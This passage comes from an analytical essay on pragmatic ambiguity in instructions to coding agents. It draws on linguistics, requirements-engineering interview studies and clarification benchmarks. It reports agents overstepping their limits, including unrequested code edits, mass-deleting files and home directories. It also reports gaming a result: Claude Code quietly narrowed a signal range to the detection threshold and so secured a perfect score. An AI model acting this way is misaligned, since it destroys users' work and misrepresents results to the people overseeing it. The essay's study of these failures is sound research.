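Similarly, "delete the old mirror" is ambiguous if the mirror contains junctions, because it could mean deleting the junctions or deleting everything they point to. If the mirror contains only ordinary files, both readings have the same effect. In both cases, readings that seemed identical differ because of a fact about the system.

But an engineer who learns about the waves still has to decide which measure the requirement calls for. When an agent learns about the junctions, it has nothing left to decide, because the developer has already told it to leave the originals alone. This suggests a test in which we suppose that the agent knows every relevant fact about the computer. If it would still need to ask what the user meant, the instruction is ambiguous. If the facts alone would have prevented the mistake, the agent made a grounding error.

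The test doesn't separate every case. Suppose the user has been working in the current clone all day, but the agent doesn't check this and deletes a file from the old one. "The repo" could have meant either clone, but the user's recent activity would have shown which one they meant. The phrase was ambiguous and the agent didn't look at its surroundings, so both labels describe part of what went wrong.

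Extending the software-engineering definition of ambiguity to all such errors would hide the fact that they need different remedies. A user can fix an ambiguous reference by giving a full path, such as `~/work/shop` instead of "the repo". A full path to the old mirror would not have saved the developer's files, because the path was correct and the junctions lay inside it. The agent needed to check where the folders led before deleting anything. De Bruijn and Dekkers blamed ambiguity for a problem only if clearer wording would have prevented it, and the September incident would not meet that condition.

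The wider definition would also make it almost impossible to measure how often wording causes agents' mistakes. Most wrong actions involve a fact that the agent didn't know or didn't use. If every such gap counted as ambiguity, even Ant's deletion of a source file would qualify, although nobody had given Ant a sentence to interpret.

The class is still useful when the facts don't settle what the user meant. Suppose a user asks an agent to back up a project that contains junctions. The agent could copy the junctions as pointers, which keeps the backup small but leaves out the files they lead to. It could also copy those files. Even an agent that knew where every junction led would have to find out which kind of backup the user wanted.

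## What the speaker implies and takes for granted

The handbook defines pragmatic ambiguity broadly enough to cover almost any difference between what a writer and a reader know and expect, but Berry and colleagues discuss only its referential and deictic forms. They name three other topics in pragmatics (conversational implicature, speech acts and conversational structure) but set them aside, saying without explanation that "they do not concern contracts and requirements documents".

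The exclusion makes some sense for a specification. A programmer won't mistake "The system shall log every error" for a question or a complaint, because it appears in a list of requirements. Specification writers also try not to rely on inference. In one of the handbook's examples, the writer states what happens if a cash machine accepts a card, then adds, "If not, the card is rejected." A colleague who hears "If the tests pass, merge the branch" understands without being told that a failed test means no merge.

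Messages to an agent don't follow these conventions. A user may be giving an order, asking a question or thinking aloud, and usually leaves a lot unsaid.

### Implicature

The philosopher Paul Grice introduced conversational implicature in lectures in 1967 and published his account in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate by giving enough information but not too much, saying what they believe to be true, keeping to the point and being clear. A hearer who assumes this can work out things the speaker hasn't said. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be pointless if the passer-by thought the garage was closed, so it implies that the garage may well be open.

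Implicature differs from ambiguity in the strict sense. The handbook mentions a mischievous reference, "I most enthusiastically recommend this candidate with no qualifications whatsoever," which can mean that the praise is unreserved or that the candidate is unqualified. In Grice's example of a damaging reference, a teacher writes about a student applying for a philosophy job and says only that his English is excellent and his attendance regular. Each word has its ordinary meaning, but the reader infers that the student is bad at philosophy because the teacher would otherwise have mentioned his ability in it.

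Grice also observed that speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. They can say, for example, "There's a garage round the corner, but it's closed."

Suppose a user types "The staging server is full" to an agent that can delete files. The sentence states a fact, but the user would have little reason to mention it without wanting something done, so the agent may infer a request to free some space. The user could cancel this inference by adding "so save the results somewhere else". If the agent had already started deleting files, it would have acted on something the user never said.

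Permissions can carry implicatures too. If a user writes "You can delete `build/`", a colleague would infer that the other folders should stay for now, since a user who wanted them deleted would probably have mentioned them. The literal meaning of the sentence neither permits nor forbids deleting those folders.

### Speech acts

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished the meaning of a sentence from what a speaker does in saying it, such as ordering, warning or promising. A speaker can use the same sentence for different acts. "You can delete the old branch" might be a permission, a polite request, or a statement that the software allows it.

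In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle set out conditions for acts such as requests. A request concerns something the hearer will do. The hearer must be able to do it, it must not be obvious that they would do it anyway, and the speaker must want it done. The words then count as an attempt to get the hearer to do it. In *Indirect Speech Acts* (1975), Searle used these conditions to explain why "Can you pass the salt?" is normally a request. The speaker asks about the hearer's ability, which is one of the conditions. Since the answer is obvious, the hearer looks for another reason for the question.

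*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* describes a recurring form of overreach in which an agent treats a discussion question or a request for an explanation as permission to change code. The researchers don't count this pattern separately from other kinds of overreach.

In one of their examples, a developer asked, "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent took this as a complaint and changed the presentation's aspect ratio to 4:3, which it called portrait, although a 4:3 slide is still wider than it is tall. The developer then explained that they wanted the whole presentation in 16:9 landscape. Taking the question as a complaint was defensible, because people often ask why something is so when they want it changed. The agent had much less support for its guess about what the complaint was, because the developer hadn't said whether slide 2 or the rest of the presentation was wrong.

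The developer in the pagination case also asked a question, "could we paginate?" The agent changed the code immediately, but this time the developer objected only that there was no way to reach the next page. An agent that took every question literally would have only answered "yes".

Searle's account explains part of the difference. Someone who says "could we" is literally asking whether something is possible, which is a common way to request it, while someone who says "why" is asking for a reason. This is only a rough guide, since a manager who asks "Why is the build still broken?" may well be ordering someone to fix it. When the purpose is unclear, the agent can answer the question and offer to make the change. Users who wanted the change then have to send one more message, but this avoids making unwanted changes that other users would have to undo.

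How an analyst interprets the speech act also affects how they classify the result. If the question about slide 2 was a request for a repair, the agent was right to attempt one but did it badly, whereas if it was only a question, any edit was overreach. The researchers labeled the episode as both overreach and misread intent.

### Common ground

Conversational structure, the third topic that Berry and colleagues set aside, concerns how people take turns, match answers to questions and repair misunderstandings. The psychologist Herbert Clark connects it with common ground, roughly the knowledge and beliefs that people share and know they share. In *Using Language* (1996), he distinguishes communal common ground, which comes from belonging to the same group, from personal common ground, which comes from shared experience. Two programmers who have never met can each assume that the other knows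 what a branch is, but they can't assume that the other remembers what a team decided at a meeting unless they both attended it.

In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), Clark and Susan Brennan describe how people add to their common ground as they talk. A hearer nods, says "right" or asks a question until both people believe that the hearer has understood well enough for their current purpose. People check more carefully when a misunderstanding would matter more, so they may repeat a phone number digit by digit but let a vague remark about the weather pass.

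An agent shares much communal ground with its users because its training data included so much of what programmers write. It usually shares much less personal ground. In a new session, the agent has no information about the team's decision unless somebody has written it down where the agent can find it. A user who has worked with the agent all week can easily forget this, because its fluent replies resemble those of a colleague who remembers.

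### What "clean up the repo" asks and permits

Someone who says "clean up the repo" is asking for a tidier repository and also giving some permission, because nobody can clean up a repository without changing, moving or deleting something. The limits of this permission are harder to work out than the request. A person who asks a colleague to tidy a shared office allows them to throw away empty cups, but probably not the contents of the filing cabinet.

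In the invented online shop's repository, a careful colleague might reason as follows.

| Item | What the colleague would probably do | What they would rely on |
|---|---|---|
| `build/` | Delete it | A program can generate the files again |
| Unsaved work in `refunds.py` | Keep it | People rarely want to lose unfinished changes |
| `notes.txt` | Keep it | A person wrote it and Git has no copy |
| `tmp/import.csv` | Keep it for now | The colleague knows that the import is still running |
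| `coupon-test` | Delete it or leave it | What the team has said about its plans for coupons |

An agent could reach the same conclusions about `build/`, `refunds.py` and `notes.txt` from general knowledge and a look at the files. It might discover that the import is still running by checking the computer's active programs. But the plans for coupons may exist only in people's memories, and then the agent can't find out by inspection whether the branch can be removed.

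Grice's cancellation test shows that none of this protection is part of the meaning of "clean up". A speaker can follow "Clean up the repo" with "and delete my notes too" without contradiction, whereas adding "but don't change anything" comes close to contradicting the request.

The user takes it for granted that a cleanup won't destroy their work, and may have forgotten that `notes.txt` exists. The protection of the notes is therefore not quite an implicature either, because an implicature is part of what the speaker means. Searle gives an extreme example of such an assumption in *Literal Meaning* (1978), where he imagines ordering a hamburger and receiving one encased in a cubic yard of solid plastic. The restaurant has brought a hamburger but hasn't done what the customer asked. Customers don't think to rule this out, and no order could rule out every such possibility.

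### Ambiguity in interviews with customers

Requirements engineers also have to interpret speech, because much of their work starts with a conversation. In *Ambiguity and tacit knowledge in requirements elicitation interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016) studied what goes wrong when a customer first describes an idea to an analyst. They held 34 simulated interviews, all with Ferrari as the analyst. The customers were seven software engineers and eleven experts in fields such as art history, healthcare and agronomy. They talked freely about their ideas for new software, but nobody could draw diagrams. Ferrari noted whatever seemed ambiguous to him, and the researchers collected 232 ambiguous fragments of speech from his notes and the recordings.

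They define ambiguity as a difference between what the customer meant and what the analyst understood, including cases where the analyst understood nothing. On their account, an analyst first gives the words an interpretation, then checks whether it is acceptable. It has to fit what the analyst believes about the system's goals, its other requirements, the customer's field and how the software might work. This gives them several categories:

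- Interpretation unclarity, where the analyst can't give the words a meaning. An art historian mentioned the "connoisseurship method", a way of attributing paintings that Ferrari had never heard of.
- Acceptance unclarity, where the words make sense but conflict with something the analyst believes. A customer spoke of fines for people who don't recycle properly, but Ferrari knew of no such fines. The customer's town did have them.
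- Multiple understanding, where the analyst sees two acceptable meanings. A customer wanted to show what was happening in "specific areas", which could have been regions or topics.
- Incorrect disambiguation, where the analyst settles on a wrong meaning. A mother wanted a baby swing whose movement could change. Ferrari thought she meant its speed, and learned only later that she meant its direction.

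A fifth category, correct disambiguation, corresponds to Chantree's innocuous ambiguity. It remained theoretical because when the analyst resolves an ambiguity correctly without noticing it, the conversation continues with no sign that the ambiguity was there.

With the domain experts, 30% of the ambiguities were interpretation unclarity and 21% were conflicts with the analyst's view of the field. With the software engineers, interpretation unclarity and multiple understanding each made up 24%. Incorrect disambiguations that Ferrari did not suspect at the time made up 7% of cases with domain experts and 1% with software engineers. The last two figures are almost certainly too low, because the researchers could count such a mistake only if something later in the interview exposed it.

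Ferrari and colleagues conclude that the lexical, syntactic and semantic clues known from written requirements accounted for very few of the ambiguities in their interviews. Some came from vague terms or from words such as "all", and a few from pronouns, but most depended on context, especially on what the analyst already had in mind. The researchers give no count for this comparison. They also say that the interviews were not a rigorous empirical study, and that the figures illustrate their view but don't prove it.

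The result also depends on the study's definition of ambiguity, which includes cases where a listener doesn't know a technical term or a sentence contradicts an earlier statement. Berry and colleagues would not call such sentences ambiguous, and counting them inevitably increases the role of context. The study is better evidence that listeners often have trouble understanding for reasons outside the wording than for any particular proportion of such cases.

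In over 90% of cases, asking about the ambiguity brought out something the customer had not said. Ferrari's question about fines, for example, led the recycling customer to explain the local rules. Ferrari and colleagues call such unstated information tacit knowledge and regard a noticed ambiguity as a good way to reach it, a use for ambiguity that specification writers rarely consider.

### Is a prompt more like an interview or a document?

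The handbook's narrower classes should cover most of what can go wrong with the wording if prompting resembles writing a specification, but they should miss a lot if it resembles an interview.

The language of prompts is closer to that of an interview. According to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, developers rarely give an agent a complete specification at the start. They refine their requests turn by turn and often change direction when they see what the agent has produced. "Could we paginate?" and "why is slide 2 showing landscape" would be strange sentences in a specification, but an analyst might hear either from a customer. The person who wrote the prompt can also explain it, at least while watching the agent work.

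Some sessions appear to be much less conversational than others. In the same study, the median session contained three user messages for Cursor and GitHub Copilot, five for Claude Code, and one for Codex. A user who sends a single message and comes back to finished work has written something like a very short specification, without the reviews a real one would get.

Prompting also differs from an interview in how soon work can begin. An analyst leaves an interview with notes and can usually correct a misunderstanding before anyone builds anything. An agent may edit files or run commands as soon as it reads the first message. Ferrari discovered what the mother meant by "change" because they kept talking about the swing's controls. An agent with the same misunderstanding might already have built a swing that changes speed.

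What users say in prompts is therefore closer to what customers say in interviews, and agents need the topics the handbook leaves out to interpret it. But many agent sessions lack the exchanges through which an analyst and a customer build common ground. Ferrari and colleagues found it useful to summarize each discussion back to the customer, which exposed some cases where the analyst had chosen the wrong meaning. An agent can do the same before it acts by stating what it plans to delete and what it will keep.

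An agent's difficulties won't match a human analyst's exactly. The connoisseurship method probably appears in a language model's training data, so the model may do better than Ferrari with specialist terms. It is more likely to have trouble with ordinary words that have a local meaning. The expert in public administration used "program" to mean his own office, and an agent that he asked to "update the program's records" could easily look for software.

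### How domain knowledge decides a reading

The water-level requirement shows that missing background can matter even in a carefully written document. Berry and colleagues, who take the example from Parnas, Asmis and Madey, admit that they saw no ambiguity in it at first. Like the engineers, they assumed that the 100-metre limit for shutting off the pumps applied to the minimum water level. The text before the requirement didn't mention waves, and in still water the minimum is also the easiest measure to program.

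Suppose, though, that rapid, regular waves make the level swing between 99 and 103 metres.

| Measure over four seconds | Approximate level | Do the pumps shut off? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 101 m | Yes |
| Median | 101 m | Yes |
| Root mean square | 101.01 m | Yes |
| Minimum | 99 m | No |

A programmer who knows about the waves can rule out the minimum, but this barely helps in choosing among the other three readings, which differ here by about a centimetre. Berry and colleagues think the requirement needs the root mean square, and say this would be the standard interpretation in many other branches of engineering. A programmer has to know that professional convention, as well as the facts about the tank, to read the requirement that way.

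An agent could face the same problem with "restart the server if memory use stays above 90% for five minutes". Some programs free memory every few seconds, so their memory use repeatedly dips and climbs. If the agent writes a script that requires every measurement to exceed 90%, the script may never restart a server that is in serious trouble. An experienced administrator would probably use an average, and might not realize that the instruction could be read any other way.

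The handbook classifies the water-level requirement as a software-engineering ambiguity, but also says that its interpretation depends heavily on the reader's background. The handbook's definition of pragmatic ambiguity includes background knowledge in the context, so the requirement would be pragmatic under that definition. The two classes overlap wherever readers interpret a requirement differently because their domain knowledge differs.

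### Simulating readers with different knowledge

Nair and Anish tried to detect such differences automatically in *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026). Retrieval augmentation means searching a collection of texts for relevant passages and giving them to a language model with the question. Their method simulates a novice, an intermediate reader and an expert by giving each a different collection of Wikipedia articles. The novice's collection contains only articles that match keywords from the specification, and the others add articles from related categories and subcategories. For a specification of a road-weather system, the novice had 99 articles, the intermediate reader had 5,385 and the expert had 31,774.

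The method works in four steps:

1. A language model picks out possibly ambiguous terms in a requirement and writes a clarifying question about each.
2. The system searches the specification for answers. If it finds them all, it treats the requirement as unambiguous.
3. Otherwise it retrieves the three most relevant passages from each collection, which stand for how each reader would understand the term.
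4. It compares these passages numerically for similarity of meaning. If it can't find one passage from each collection that are all sufficiently alike, it marks the requirement as pragmatically ambiguous.

Nair and Anish tested the method on two American transport specifications with 288 requirements in total. Two experts in the field had marked 76 of them as pragmatically ambiguous. The researchers used 60% of the data to set the similarity threshold and tested on the rest. With GPT-4o-mini, the best of four models overall, the method had an F2 score of 0.74 on one document and 0.76 on the other. F2 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes missed ambiguities more than false alarms.

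This is a moderate result. The method classified 75% of the requirements correctly in the first document and 80% in the second. A checker that labeled every requirement unambiguous would have been right about 74% of the time, though it would have found no ambiguities. The test sets were also small, with about fifteen ambiguous requirements each. Before they decided, the experts had seen novice, intermediate and expert readings generated by GPT-4, which Nair and Anish acknowledge may have influenced them.

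The method also suggests clearer wording, using passages from the specification and the simulated expert's collection of articles. The same experts generally rated these suggestions well, but some of the failures show how unreliable background from the collection can be. A large collection gives the simulated expert more information without showing which of it applies. For example, one requirement asked a traffic-data system to calculate "measures of effectiveness", and the suggested rewrite specified irrelevant measurements of daylight in lux. The rewrite was much more precise than the original and would have misled a programmer more.

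### Does the class explain too much?

The main objection to bringing the handbook's excluded topics into the class is that every complaint could then count as pragmatic ambiguity. Whenever an agent deletes a file and its user complains, someone can say afterwards that the user expected the file to survive and the agent didn't know. The deleted home directories would qualify, since none of those users had asked the agent to spare the directory. If every unstated expectation makes an instruction pragmatically ambiguous, no incident could count against the explanation, and it would not help anyone predict which instruction will fail next.

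Published definitions differ on what counts as ambiguity and how to classify it. Ferrari and colleagues count as ambiguity any difference between what a customer means and what an analyst understands. Nair and Anish's opening example of pragmatic ambiguity is "real-time", which might require updates every minute or every millisecond. The handbook would probably call that term vague. A classification by Massey and others, which Ferrari and colleagues describe, has no pragmatic class and records missing details as incompleteness.

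Listeners also disagree about what is unclear. In *Interview Review*, Spoletini, Ferrari and colleagues had 42 students take part in practice interviews about mobile app ideas. During the interviews, the analysts noticed 32% of the ambiguities that were eventually found. They and a second group of reviewers found the other 68% by listening to recordings, but only 5% of the total came up in both an analyst's review and an outside reviewer's. Spoletini and colleagues see this as a reason to have two people review each interview. It could equally mean that almost any remark will seem incomplete to somebody, especially since the instructions told students to mark anything they wanted the customer to explain in more detail.

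The best reply is to classify the instruction by whether informed readers disagree about it before they know what happened. In this version of Davis's test, ten people who do the same kind of work would receive the instruction and the files and messages the agent could have seen. Each would write down what they would do and what they would leave alone. If they split between incompatible plans, and a change of context would settle the matter with the wording unchanged, the instruction is pragmatically ambiguous. If they agree and the agent did something else, the agent lacked or ignored knowledge that competent readers share. If they agree and the user wanted something else, the instruction was underspecified, because the user left out information the readers could not infer.

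This definition makes the class much smaller and leads to predictions that could be wrong. Agents should fail more often on instructions that divide the readers than on those that don't. Extra context, such as a note about the team's plans for coupons, should also prevent many of those failures without a change in wording. If agents failed just as often where all ten readers agreed, pragmatic ambiguity would be a poor explanation of their mistakes. Nair and Anish's method applies a similar idea to specifications, using collections of articles instead of human readers.

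Under this test, "clean up the repo" would probably be ambiguous about the `coupon-test` branch, which some readers would delete and others would leave, but it would not be ambiguous about the user's home directory, which no competent reader would delete. Readers might also disagree about whether the question about slide 2 called for an edit, though few would have changed the slides to 4:3. That episode may therefore involve both a real ambiguity about whether the developer was requesting an edit and a separate mistake about how to fix the slides.

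The test's result still depends on how much the readers know. Ten outsiders lack the personal common ground that a user shares with a long-standing colleague, so they may disagree about a sentence that the colleague would have understood at once. This matters less for an agent in its first session, because it is an outsider too.

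## How language models choose a reading and when they ask

An agent settles on one reading of its instructions while its language model is generating text, before the agent runs a command.

### From an instruction to an action

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it uses all the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. It then selects one, often with some randomness, and adds it to the text.

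Suppose a user asks an agent to "remove duplicate orders" from a file that lists orders 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The agent could keep one copy of each order, which leaves 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or remove every order that appears more than once, which leaves 1, 3 and 5. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, give the same two readings for a request about a list of numbers. The agent might proceed like this:

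1. It opens the file and finds repeated order numbers.
2. It writes a short program to remove them. The line that selects which entries to keep follows one of the two readings.
3. It runs the program, which overwrites the file.
4. It adds up the month's sales from the shortened file.
5. It tells the user that it has removed the duplicate orders, and gives the total.

If the program removed both copies, two real orders are missing and the total is too low. The final message repeats the user's phrase and is accurate on either reading, so the user may not suspect anything. The agent could have compared the readings before it wrote the program, or noticed that the total was oddly small. But after the third step, the file no longer contains orders 2 and 4, and the agent's own program is part of the text it works from.

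### Which kinds of ambiguity cost models most

Yang and colleagues measured how much different kinds of ambiguity affect the code that models write. They took 1,304 clearly worded programming tasks and had the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each one four times, adding a different kind of ambiguity each time. They named the resulting benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, Orchid. These are some of its rewritten requirements:

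- Lexical: return the strings that "contain given pattern". A pattern could be literal text or a regular expression, which is a formula for matching text.
- Syntactic: "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it." The word "it" could mean the sorted list or the original one.
- Semantic: "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list.
- Vagueness: "return the product of the digits" of a number. The program could multiply all the digits or only some of them.

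Orchid's labels don't match the handbook's. Berry and colleagues would call the pronoun a referential ambiguity, and their semantic class is mainly about logical scope, which "duplicate occurrences" doesn't involve. Orchid uses "vagueness" to mean omitted detail, so those requirements are incomplete under Kamsties and colleagues' rule. Yang and colleagues left out pragmatic ambiguity because it rarely arises in requirements for a single function.

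Six models, released between March 2023 and January 2025, each wrote five programs for every version of a task. The researchers ran the programs against the original task's tests. The table shows the median drop in success rate across the six models, in percentage points, calculated from the published results.

| Kind of ambiguity | 164 tasks from HumanEval+ | First 164 tasks from BigCodeBench | Other 976 tasks from BigCodeBench |
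|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Syntactic | 3.3 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Semantic | 3.5 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Vagueness | 9.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

In the HumanEval+ tasks, omitted detail did the most damage for five of the six models. In the largest set, semantic ambiguity was the worst for all six, though people had not checked those rewritten tasks one by one. Syntactic ambiguity usually did little damage. The order of the classes depends heavily on the tasks, so these results can't show that one class is generally more dangerous than another.

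Medians are safer than averages here because of two strange results. GPT-4 lost 27 to 32 points on the BigCodeBench tasks whatever the kind of ambiguity, while no other model lost more than 11. Yang and colleagues attribute this loss to ambiguity, but its uniformity suggests something else about the rewritten tasks may have affected GPT-4. On the HumanEval+ tasks with syntactic ambiguity, Claude 3.5 lost 31 points, while the other models each lost less than four.

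A failed test also doesn't always mean the model misread the requirement. The original digits task was to multiply only the odd digits, so the expected answer for 3526 is 15, but a program that multiplies all the digits returns 180. Most programmers given the shortened sentence would multiply all the digits, and it would be unfair to say they had misunderstood it.

The typical losses are small for tasks meant to have two plausible readings. A model that chose at random between two equally likely readings would fail about half of the tasks it could otherwise do, so the models must usually have chosen the original reading, perhaps because other clues pointed to it. In the "pattern" task, for instance, the function is named `filter_by_substring`, which strongly suggests literal text. Many of Orchid's ambiguities may therefore be innocuous in Chantree's sense.

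Other benchmarks for coding agents tend to classify tasks by how someone made them unclear. *ClarEval* (2026), for example, omits information, removes constraints, and replaces precise terms with vague ones. These categories help test whether an agent asks questions, but they don't show whether word meaning or sentence structure causes more trouble.

### Whether models disambiguate unconsciously

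An agent that picks one meaning of "duplicate" without mentioning another behaves like a person who disambiguates unconsciously. But "unconsciously" also implies that the person didn't notice the other meaning, and it is much harder to establish whether anything similar happens in a model.

However, models can produce alternative readings when asked. Yang and colleagues asked five of their models whether each requirement was ambiguous, without having them write any code. Claude 3.5 flagged at least 94% of the requirements in every ambiguous class, but it also flagged nearly all the clear ones, so about half of its warnings were false. The other models' warnings were about as unreliable. A model that called everything ambiguous would have done roughly as well, and the question may have prompted the models to look for problems.

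The models were worse at explaining what was unclear. For syntactic ambiguity in the first BigCodeBench set, 73% of Claude 3.5's answers recognised an ambiguity without locating it. Another 8% only located it, and a further 17% located it and offered plausible readings or ways to clarify. GPT-4 graded these answers, and its grades agreed with human judgement on 96% of a sample of 50.

So a model may fail to mention a second reading even though it could have described one if asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, wrote out both readings in Choi and colleagues' card game before it chose one. An agent's choice is better called silent than unconscious, because nobody has tested whether the agent is unaware of the other reading.

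Models may also differ from people in how stable their readings are. Yang and colleagues compared programs that the same model wrote for the same requirement, and counted a conflict when two programs passed different tests. On HumanEval+ tasks, the conflict rate rose from 14% with clear wording to 28% with ambiguous wording for GPT-4, and from 6% to 22% for Qwen-2.5-Coder. A person who takes the first meaning that comes to mind might well take the same one the next day, but Davis's test can't confirm this because it compares different people.

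These results also do not show whether models miss more ambiguities than people do. The studies of requirements readers used different texts and measures, and in Madge and colleagues' block-building comparison the models asked more relevant questions than the human players had.

### Two agents and a range of numbers

In May 2026 a physicist gave two agents, Claude Code and Codex, the same instructions for a gravitational-wave search and found that they acted on them differently (Inguglia, 2026, *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*). Gravitational waves are ripples in space that colliding black holes produce. Each agent had to add 100 simulated signals to simulated detector noise and then try to find them. The search counted a signal as detected if its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), a measure of how clearly it stands out, was above 8.

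The signals in the first run were so strong that both agents found all of them. For the second run, Inguglia told the agents to rescale the signals to "SNR in [7, 50]".

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Range it used for the signals | 8 to 48 | 7 to 50 |
| Weakest signal as measured | 9.23 | 7.97 |
| Signals detected | 100 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

Claude Code raised the minimum of the stated range to the detection threshold without telling anyone, which almost guaranteed a perfect score. Codex used the range as stated and missed one signal. Neither asked whether the range should include signals too weak to detect.

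Inguglia treats this as two interpretations of an ambiguous instruction and doesn't call either agent wrong, though he considers Codex's interpretation more faithful to the text. The notation has only one standard meaning, since square brackets include both ends of a range. The instruction left implicit how the range related to the threshold. A reader could infer that every signal should be detectable, but that wouldn't explain why Claude Code also lowered the maximum to 48. The change looks more like a constraint violation than a second reading of "[7, 50]".

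The experiment is in effect Davis's test with two AI agents as readers. Unlike in Davis's test, nobody asked the agents what the sentence meant, so Inguglia could compare only their actions. Agents can act differently for reasons other than the wording. In Yang and colleagues' first BigCodeBench set, programs from different models conflicted 57% of the time when the requirement was ambiguous and 51% when it was clear, so most of the disagreement did not come from the added ambiguity.

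A fairer test would run each agent many times on the original instruction and many times on a clarified one, such as "from 7 to 50, including signals below the detection threshold". If the agents disagreed much less on the clarified instruction, the original wording probably caused the disagreement. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar check for everyday use, where a developer generates several programs from one requirement and treats differences between them as a warning. This should work better with repeated runs of one fairly consistent model than with a mixture of models.

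The command that started Codex gave only the name of the instruction file. Before the first run, Codex asked whether to carry out the instructions, summarize them or review them for technical problems. Claude Code started work at once. The uncertainty was about the speech act, since a file of instructions can be an order or a document for discussion. The intended reading here seems obvious only to someone who knows why the file was there.

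### Whether agents ask about missing details

The main experiments on clarification use software problems with details removed, so they test underspecified instructions more than ambiguous ones. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 real problem reports, known as issues, from public software projects. GPT-4o wrote a shorter version of each that left out much of the detail. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user and answered questions using the full report.

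When the instructions did not mention asking questions, the agents almost never asked any. The researchers then gave agents either a full or a shortened issue and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. They told agents in the neutral prompt that they could ask if anything was unclear, and in the strongest prompt that asking was critical to success. The table counts a missed question when the agent asked nothing about a shortened issue in its first three turns, and a needless question when it asked about a full one.

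| Model | Missed, neutral prompt | Needless, neutral prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Needless, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When encouraged to ask questions, Llama asked about nearly every issue. Qwen asked no questions under any prompt. Only Claude Sonnet 4 became better at telling shortened issues from full ones without asking more needless questions. These results are a poor sign for the older models, because GPT-4o had removed so much from the shortened issues that they should have been easy to recognise. Real reports that lack information tend to keep more technical detail, such as error messages.

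Getting answers improved some models' results by as much as 74% over working from the shortened issue alone. When the prompt required agents to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many shortened issues as full ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 54%. But the simulated user always cooperated and could tell the agent which files to change, and many people who report a fault would not know that.

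Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, using models from early 2026. They hid three to five obstacles in each of 300 tasks. Of these obstacles, 42% were missing information, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. The "ambiguous" group includes requests that are vague by the handbook's definition, such as an instruction to handle part of a version number "appropriately". Agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about a real obstacle and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

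The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, all details given | Database tasks, agent has to ask | Software tasks, all details given | Software tasks, agent has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
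| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The models did badly partly because they asked too few questions. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the obstacles in the database tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex resolved only 14%. In the software tasks, no model resolved more than 37%. The scoring also exaggerates the effect, since an agent that resolved three of four obstacles would still normally fail the task. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could hardly ever solve by guessing, so the results don't measure how often agents need to ask about a typical instruction.

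The newest models do much better when told to clarify the task before they start. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client, then wrote the software without further help. In a separate run that also began after the client had been questioned, the researchers asked the agent about the client's requirements, so that their questions could not influence the software.

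GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on understanding the requirements and delivered software that passed every test in 67 of the 100 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% and passed 63. Across nine models, those with higher understanding scores also tended to deliver more working software (a correlation of 0.89), though a generally stronger model would probably do better at both. Li and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to identify the requirements in the original conversations, which might have favoured it slightly. Because the prompt required clarification, the scores don't show whether these models would have asked on their own.

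*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes another benchmark, with 285 underspecified tasks, on which models' questioning strategies also varied widely. In *CONTRA* (July 2026), Nöther, Singla and Radanovic reported that agents occasionally took incomplete or ambiguous instructions to extremes without asking, such as by mass-deleting files or messages. However, the tools were simulated, and the researchers were searching for setups that would cause harm.

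### Asking before the work or during it

Li and colleagues had agents ask all their questions first, because a client may not be available throughout a long project. In the original Upwork conversations where new requirements came up after the first request, an average of 69% of them appeared in the first quarter of the recorded exchange. This seems to support asking questions early, although the records don't show when the freelancers started programming.

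Trinh and colleagues, by contrast, found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 11% of the obstacles in a database task when it had only the written description, and 61% when it could also explore the database. An instruction to count "quick pit stops" may look complete until the agent finds that the database records times but doesn't define "quick". Contradictions were easier to find from the description alone, since it often contained both conflicting statements.

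The findings are compatible if agents inspect the available material before they ask questions. In Li and colleagues' study, agents could inspect the supplied files during the questioning but could not start building. The Claude Sonnet models in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' study tended to explore the code first and then ask only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained nearly as much information with four questions per task as Qwen did with six.

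So an agent told to delete files can safely list them, check their dates and see what uses them before deciding whether to ask. The best time to ask is after the agent has learned what it can by reading and before it changes anything that would be hard to restore. In the orders example, that is between the first and third steps.

### Whether naming the class helps

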